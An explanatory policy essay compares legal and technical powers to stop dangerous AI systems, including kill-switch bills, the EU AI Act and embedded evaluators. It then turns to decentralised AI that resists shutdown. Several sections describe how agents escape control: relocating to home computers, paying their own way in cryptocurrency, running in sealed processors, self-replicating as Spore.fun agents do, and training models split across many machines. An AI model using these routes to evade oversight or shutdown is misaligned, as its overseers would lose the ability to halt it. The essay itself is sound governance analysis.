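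In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a further reason for not legislating, saying that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). That is a real drawback if companies respond to national laws by withholding their products. But Britain lost access to two models in June because of an American decision, without passing any law of its own.

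### The European stop button

The European Union's AI Act places the power to stop a system much closer to its users. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many AI tools used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse their output, and can bring them to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In a hospital, the staff responsible for a tool could stop it without a minister's permission, but only for their own hospital.

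Article 14 adds a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but one person can still stop the system. This is sensible where a mistaken match could lead to an arrest and a needless stop does little harm. However, national or EU law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are the uses in which a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom.

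These duties were not yet in force in December 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 14 is also a poor fit for existential risk. It covers only high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by what people use them for, so a general-purpose model is not high-risk just because it is very capable. The Act has separate rules for such models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. This power is closer to the American proposal, but it concerns the European market and cannot halt a training run in California.

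### Acting before a model exists

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to be able to intervene earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

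The power to block training would cover the unreleased models that the AI Kill Switch Act may miss. The waiting period in Amodei's plan would take effect automatically, so no official would have to produce evidence for a pause or accept the blame if it proved needless. Evaluators could use the time to look for problems, but two or three months may be too short to find them. The law would also need a precise test of what makes a model "much stronger", or companies would take many small steps to avoid the wait.

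David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small competitor. But the plan's content matters more than its origin, and a power to block training would also apply to Anthropic.

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would each work within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove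 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

None of these assessors can stop a model. Bank examiners work for authorities that can close a bank or order it to change its practices, whereas METR can only tell the company, and then the public, what it has found. Its findings may still lead a company to act, and they give a government evidence that does not come from the company alone. A delay in publication could be harmful if the danger is urgent. Because METR works inside both companies, a mistake in its methods could leave the same danger unnoticed in both.

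### One official or several

The schemes give the power to stop to very different people.

| Scheme | Who can order a stop | What the order reaches | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Large hosted models | Review by the Secretary, then a court |
| British amendment | A government minister | Data centres in the UK and the AI systems in them | Report to Parliament, and the High Court if officials enforce the rules |
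| Senate duty-of-care talks | A court, at the government's request | Models that pose catastrophic risks | A judge must agree first |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | Their own organisation's use of it | The organisation's own rules |
| Amodei's plan | The government | Risky training | Outside tests supply evidence |
| Embedded assessors | Nobody | Nothing directly | Publication, subject to redactions |

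The AI Kill Switch Act is designed for speed, since one person decides and an appeal does not delay the order. Its protection against abuse comes late. If a company petitions at the end of its 48 hours and the Secretary, who issued the order, takes the full five days to respond, the company gets its first answer a week after the order. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $190 million in revenue during that week. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order.

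An official could exploit this without issuing an order, because the threat of a shutdown might be enough to make a company drop a policy the government disliked or hire someone it favoured. The Secretary could also abuse the power to suspend individual accounts by trying to cut off a newspaper or an opposition party after an incident, on the grounds that its account was a risk. The proportionality requirement should prevent that, but only a court could enforce it against an unwilling Secretary.

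Consulting two other officials adds information but little independence, because the president can dismiss all three. A president who wanted to punish a company could pressure each of them, which would be a common-cause failure.

An independent panel would provide a better check. Suppose it has three members who judge independently, and each would support a justified order with probability 0.9 and an abusive one with probability 0.2. A majority would support 97.2% of justified orders and 10.4% of abusive ones. If the panel had to approve each order in advance and took two days to meet, it would block most abusive orders but delay every stop by two days. If the Secretary could act at once and the order lapsed after two days without the panel's support, justified stops would begin immediately and about 90% of abusive ones would end within two days.

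The panel would also end 2.8% of justified stops by mistake. If the order instead continued unless all three members voted to lift it, that figure would fall to 0.1%, but only 51% of abusive orders would end. A two-day limit suits a model that leaks customers' data, but keeping the system off until all three members agree that it can run is safer for a model that might cause human extinction.

A judge could do the same job, and courts can grant temporary orders within hours when the evidence is ready. Neither a judge nor the Secretary could act in time against dangers that unfold in minutes, so the company's own automatic stop would have to come first.

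An official can also misuse the power by doing nothing. The House bill permits the Secretary to order a stop but never requires it, and no one else can use this power if the Secretary refuses. A dangerous model could be left running because a company has influence over the Secretary, or because the government fears losing its lead over China. Giving a second official an independent power to order a stop would reduce this risk but increase the risk of abuse. If each official would fail to act in 20% of real emergencies, both would fail in only 4%, provided their failures were unrelated. But if each had a 5% chance of abusing the power in a given year, the chance of abuse by at least one would rise to almost 10%.

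The House bill also leaves out the government's own systems. A model the military trained and ran for itself would earn no revenue and have no outside customers, so the bill wouldn't apply to it. Someone planning the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe could therefore shut down other people's models while keeping their own running. Buterin's weekly signatures would make such an exemption much harder, but they require hardware that nobody has built yet.

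## Decentralised AI that no one can stop

A court or a minister can stop an AI system only if someone receives the order and can carry it out. In a May 2026 paper, Hu and Rong argue that decentralised AI can fail one or both of these conditions. They trace the problem to six layers of an AI system that its builders can each centralise or spread out. One layer is the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools.

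| Layer | Centralised | Decentralised | What the authorities lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A company keeps the weights and sells access | Anyone can download, alter and share the weights | The power to withdraw the model |
| Training | A company uses its own data centre | Strangers train the model together over the internet | A single site where they can halt training |
| Compute | A cloud company runs the system | Home computers run it, or an open market where anyone can hire out chips | A host that can cut it off |
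| Harness | The provider sets the tools and safeguards | Anyone can change them, and some agents change their own | A fixed product to test |
| Identity | The user is a verified customer | The user is anonymous, or the agent acts for nobody | A person to contact |
| Ownership | One company can change or stop the system | Many people must vote, or nobody has an override | Someone able to obey an order |

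According to Hu and Rong, governance can fail even if no layer is fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation accumulates across layers. An agent on an ordinary cloud service can move to a home computer when a government applies pressure. If it holds its own cryptocurrency, nobody can cut its budget.

But an agent needs a computer, a working harness and money all at once, so the authorities can stop it by cutting off any one of them. Suppose they have an independent 50% chance of stopping it at each of the six layers. Their overall chance of stopping it is then 98%. If decentralisation cuts the chance at every layer to 10%, the overall chance falls to 47%, but if five layers are at 10% and the sixth is at 90%, it is 94%. Partial decentralisation does make the agent harder to stop, but a single centralised layer can undo most of the effect. The authorities' real chances are probably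 lower than these figures, because an owner who hides well also makes the servers and money harder to find.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The loss of control is most permanent at the model layer. Within days of an open-weight model's release, people post altered versions, some with the safeguards removed. Hu and Rong cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that the usual tools for closed models, such as filters and central monitoring, give no reliable assurance for open ones. Companies still have a strong motive to release weights, because doing so can attract developers even if a company can't match the leaders' spending.

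People may still be able to stop an AI system when copies of its weights can no longer be recalled, because weights do nothing until someone runs them and large models need a lot of hardware. At four bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a small desktop computer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and usually needs a server with several specialised chips. Investigators have a better chance of finding that server than a desktop computer, but this advantage may disappear once smaller models can do the same work.

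### Two gaps and four conditions

Hu and Rong describe two ways governance fails. In an accountability gap, the authorities can't identify anyone to hold responsible. In an incapacitation gap, they know who is responsible, but that person can't change or stop the system. Either gap can occur without the other. For example, the authorities may have no one to hold responsible for an anonymous agent on a rented server, but the hosting company can still switch it off.

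Philosophers have long discussed cases in which many people contributed to a harm, or nobody could have foreseen what a machine would do. Hu and Rong think decentralised AI goes further because there may be no responsible person at all. This seems too strong for most systems. Someone launched the agent, even if nobody knows who, and the law could hold that person liable for what it did later, much as it can hold the keeper of an escaped tiger liable. The accountability gap is therefore largely a problem of identifying that person, but identifying them would not close the incapacitation gap.

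Legal devices cannot stop these systems either. Arbel and colleagues, whom Hu and Rong discuss, propose a new kind of company that people own and AI systems operate. It would give victims someone to sue, but its owners might be no more able to stop the AI systems than anyone else.

Rules of every kind, in Hu and Rong's account, work by telling someone what to do. This applies to licences and safety tests as much as to fines and prison, since somebody has to apply for the licence or submit the system for testing. They list four conditions that such rules presuppose, and explain how decentralised AI can break each one:

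- Identifiability: there must be someone to address. An anonymous developer can copy a model and launch it through a program on a blockchain. It may also be unclear what the rule applies to, because one agent can be many running copies.
- Detectability: someone must be able to see whether the system complies. Some agents run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into.
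- Jurisdiction: the authority must have power over whoever it addresses. Activity can move abroad, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021.
- Responsiveness: the person addressed must understand the order and be able to change the system by obeying it. A developer who has given up control can cooperate fully without any effect.

Most of these failures are matters of degree. A sealed processor hides an agent's reasoning but not the messages it sends or the payments it makes on a public ledger. The machine's owner can still unplug it, though an agent with money could rent another machine. The failure of responsiveness is the most serious, because better investigation or closer cooperation between countries would not fix it.

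### What happened to Tornado Cash

The main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of non-AI programs on the Ethereum blockchain. It pools users' cryptocurrency and pays it out again, which hides who paid whom. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The programs kept running because no one, including Pertsev, could change them.

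The United States had sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, that the unchangeable programs were not property that the Treasury could block, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. The programs were unstoppable because nobody could change them, and this also put them outside the sanctions law, but the people who wrote them could still be prosecuted.

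Hu and Rong cite research showing that transactions fell sharply while the sanctions lasted, because intermediaries, the businesses that connect users to the programs, complied. They stress that the programs themselves survived and that prison "had no causal purchase on the running code", but the sanctions did reduce how much people used it.

They also argue that deterrence failed, since the threat of prison did not stop the programs. But deterrence is aimed at people who haven't acted yet, and a developer who followed Pertsev's trial may hesitate to release something similar. The operators of most of Ethereum's computers could also, in principle, disable the programs by adopting new software, as they did to reverse the theft from The DAO in 2016.

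Intermediaries would help less against a dangerous AI agent than against Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash does nothing unless people send it money, so driving away its users reduced the harm. If sanctions drove away 90% of an AI agent's customers, the agent might still earn enough from the rest to pay for the one server it needed.

### Agents that pay their own way

Hu and Rong's example of an AI system with both gaps is Spore.fun, which they had studied in 2025. Each Spore.fun agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and pays for its own computing, which runs on sealed processors in an open network called Phala. When the total market value of its token passes a threshold, the agent creates offspring. These differ randomly from their parent in how often they post online, the style of their instructions and some of their financial settings. The system has produced five generations. The people who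 launched it can't inspect the agents, seize their funds or shut them down.

Hu and Rong do not measure how capable these agents are. They describe agents posting, issuing tokens and reproducing, none of which comes close to threatening human survival. The agents would also run out of money if people stopped buying their tokens. Spore.fun is good evidence that someone can build an agent without an off switch, but not that such an agent can support itself through useful work or hold out against a government determined to find its machines.

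That could change quickly, without many generations of random variation, because anyone can give the same design a stronger model as soon as a company publishes one. The abilities of unstoppable agents will therefore tend to follow those of the best open-weight models, which companies train in ordinary data centres.

### The No-Off Problem

A model could also have no single owner from the start. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a scheme in which many participants train a model together and own it in proportion to the computing power they contribute. Alexander Long works at Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet.

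Each participant's machine holds only a piece of the model, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to a machine with the next piece. To use the finished model, people buy credentials from those who trained it. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) explains that nobody must ever hold the full set of weights, because anyone who did could run the model elsewhere and the credentials would lose their value. The aim is to make extracting a usable copy take more computing than training the model from scratch.

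This creates what Long calls the No-Off Problem. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a scattered model keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its pieces. Participants earn money from it, which gives them a reason to stay and newcomers a reason to join. A model that was good at influencing people could recruit more participants.

Suppose a model is split into 100 pieces, and 100 machines hold each piece. If each of the 10,000 owners independently leaves with probability 0.9, a particular piece disappears with probability 0.9^100, or about 27 in a million. The chance that any of the 100 pieces disappears is then about 0.3%, so the model almost certainly survives the loss of nine-tenths of its machines. If each owner leaves with probability 0.95, the chance that the model breaks is 45%.

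If the 100 machines that hold one piece all went offline together, the model would stop, even though 99% of the network was still running. Because nobody has a complete copy, the participants would have to train that piece again. To stop the model this way, authorities would need to know which machines hold the piece and take them offline before the network copied it elsewhere. They could not do this to an open-weight model, because every copy is complete.

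Long suggests sabotage as another emergency measure. A network might require participants to put down a deposit, which they lose if a spot check finds that their calculations are false. Someone willing to lose many deposits could keep joining and submitting bad updates until the training failed. This wouldn't work if the network could check every calculation with little computation, or if the model had already finished training.

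### Why Long still expects less risk

Long argues that the scheme would reduce risk overall despite the No-Off Problem, partly because it spreads power. If a few companies' models tutor most of the world's children, those companies influence what a generation believes. Under shared ownership, small countries and their citizens could contribute computing and get a say in the design. Companies would also have less reason to race if they could build better models by pooling their computing than by competing.

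Another reason to decentralise training is that everyone could see the data and methods used, which would make hidden flaws easier to find. A further reason is that nobody would hold the full weights, so nobody could remove the safeguards without the agreement of other participants.

If extraction is impractical, that last protection is a substantial advantage over publishing weights. Long overstates the benefit of openness by saying it would remove the whole risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. A participant could try to plant such behaviour through the updates it submits, and a model can develop an ability that nobody expected from reading its training data. Shared ownership also doesn't guarantee shared control, because influence would go to whoever has the most chips, much as it goes to a few large token holders in most DAOs. The argument about racing also depends on a network of volunteers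 and investors being able to gather more computing power than the largest companies.

### How far decentralised training has come

Slow connections are the main technical obstacle to decentralised training, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, sending one full update for a model with 671 billion parameters takes about eight days. Training such a model takes about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

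Developers get round this by having the machines communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares only the overall change to the model, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Machines can also round the numbers they send from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or send only the most important ones. The loss grows as more machines take part. Eight machines achieve about as much as two-thirds of the same computing power would in one place, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that this share would fall to a sixth with 10,000 machines.

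Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the best, suits scattered machines better. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which a machine can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, with attempts from more than 800 machines. But it started from an existing model, so the network did only the later part of the training. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, is a bigger step. Hu and Rong report that participants who did not have to trust one another trained it from scratch over the public internet.

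These efforts were still small compared with frontier AI training. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed runs of this kind had used about a thousandth as much computation as the biggest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B was still in training, on a network with about 1/300 of the capacity of a leading data centre.

But decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the thousandfold gap would shrink to about 250-fold by December 2026, and Epoch AI calculated that it would close in about five and a half years, in 2031. The group doubted that the growth could last that long, because it would depend on someone supplying the chips.

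Bitcoin is the most encouraging precedent for people who think somebody will build such a network. Long points out that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times what the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. Epoch AI instead compares the value of the equipment. Bitcoin's is worth about $30 billion, roughly the cost of one gigawatt-sized AI data centre. This is a better measure because mining machines can't train models, so participants would have to buy new hardware. By that measure, a network as successful as Bitcoin could afford a frontier training run, but it would not have far more computing power than the big companies, as Long's case against racing requires it to have.

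A model can be dangerous without being the most advanced. If frontier models learn to do something catastrophic, decentralised ones may be able to do it some years later, as chips and training methods improve. Inspections of large data centres would not catch these decentralised models, and neither would chip licences that exempt consumer hardware.

### Last resorts

Governments would have few options against an AI system that had already spread around the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

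One way to stop such an AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. The pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions, with enough time between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, a building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, so many data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. People would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

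Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but it would be hard. The largest network operators could withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but nearly all of them would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target because American organisations run nine of its 12 sets of root servers. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

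The number of physical connections makes cutting them less reliable. The internet has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that closing the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. A shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and industry. It would only contain the AI system, so people would still have to find and delete the remaining copies without using the internet to coordinate.

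The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would track it down and delete it. A tightly controlled hunter might lose to an opponent without such limits, but giving it enough freedom to win might create a second rogue AI. The hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because governments could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. Vermeer considers such programs more promising than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative.

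These odds are poor, but the paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer told Hall that stopping an AI system worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do", but that local action could have been enough for the incidents so far. A local switch needs to be used before the system has copied itself elsewhere, when the evidence of danger is likely to be weakest.

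### Rules built into the protocols

Hu and Rong would rather build limits into the systems that agents depend on than give orders to the agents or their owners, because orders work only if they are obeyed. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative rules, which govern something people can already do, and constitutive rules, which define what counts as doing it. A player who breaks the rule about how bishops move, for example, is no longer playing chess. Similarly, a network's protocol, the shared rules that its software follows, can make a forbidden action impossible.

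Their examples are two draft standards for Ethereum. ERC-8004 sets up public registers of agents' identities, reputations and test results. An agent that doesn't register can't build a reputation, and customers who use the system won't find it. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job. The standard can also block agents with poor reputations from taking jobs.

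Neither standard fully solves the problem it addresses. ERC-8004 gives an agent a lasting identity but doesn't identify a person who could compensate its victims. ERC-8183 can withhold payment, but that doesn't stop an agent that has savings or isn't working for money. An evaluator colluding with a criminal customer could also approve payment for a harmful job. Hu and Rong present both standards as early experiments, and neither was widely used when they wrote.

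Rules of this kind give great power to the people who write them, such as chip designers and the developers who maintain a blockchain. Hu and Rong therefore set four ethical conditions. Legitimacy requires some form of democratic authorisation, like that behind building codes that require fire exits. Votes by token holders are a weak substitute because they exclude everyone who owns no tokens. Contestability means that people can challenge and revise the rules, for example through upgrade procedures or expiry dates. Transparency requires both published code and an explanation of the rules and their trade-offs that people can understand. Non-domination means that no designer, wealthy investor or operator can use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others.

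Contestability conflicts with the reason for building rules into a protocol. If a vote can change the rules, whoever wins or buys the vote can remove the safeguards, but if nobody can change them, a mistake in them becomes as hard to stop as the agents were. Hu and Rong admit that no existing proposal satisfies all four conditions.

### Copying the protocol and leaving

An agent can also move to a blockchain with laxer rules, or someone can copy the code and delete the restrictions. Hu and Rong acknowledge this risk, which they call enforcement migration, but argue that it is easier to deal with than anonymous agents because relatively few people and companies build the underlying systems.

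Copying a protocol's code costs almost nothing, but it doesn't bring over the protocol's customers. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month from honest work on a protocol with strict rules, and would earn only $100 from the same work on a lax copy with fewer customers. It gains by leaving only if work that the strict rules forbid pays more than $900 a month. A strict protocol can therefore keep agents built mainly to trade, but it can do little to keep an agent whose owner built it to do harm and doesn't mind losing money.

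Rules in hardware would be harder to escape, because few companies can make advanced chips. If those chips ran only while someone renewed their licences, an agent would face the same limit on every blockchain. But the limit would depend on governments giving orders to identifiable companies, which is the kind of governance that Hu and Rong say decentralised AI defeats. They accept that policy would still have a role further up the supply chain, where there are still companies to regulate. That would make decentralised AI governable for as long as it needs new chips from those companies. The limit would not apply to agents that can manage with published weights and the chips already in people's homes.
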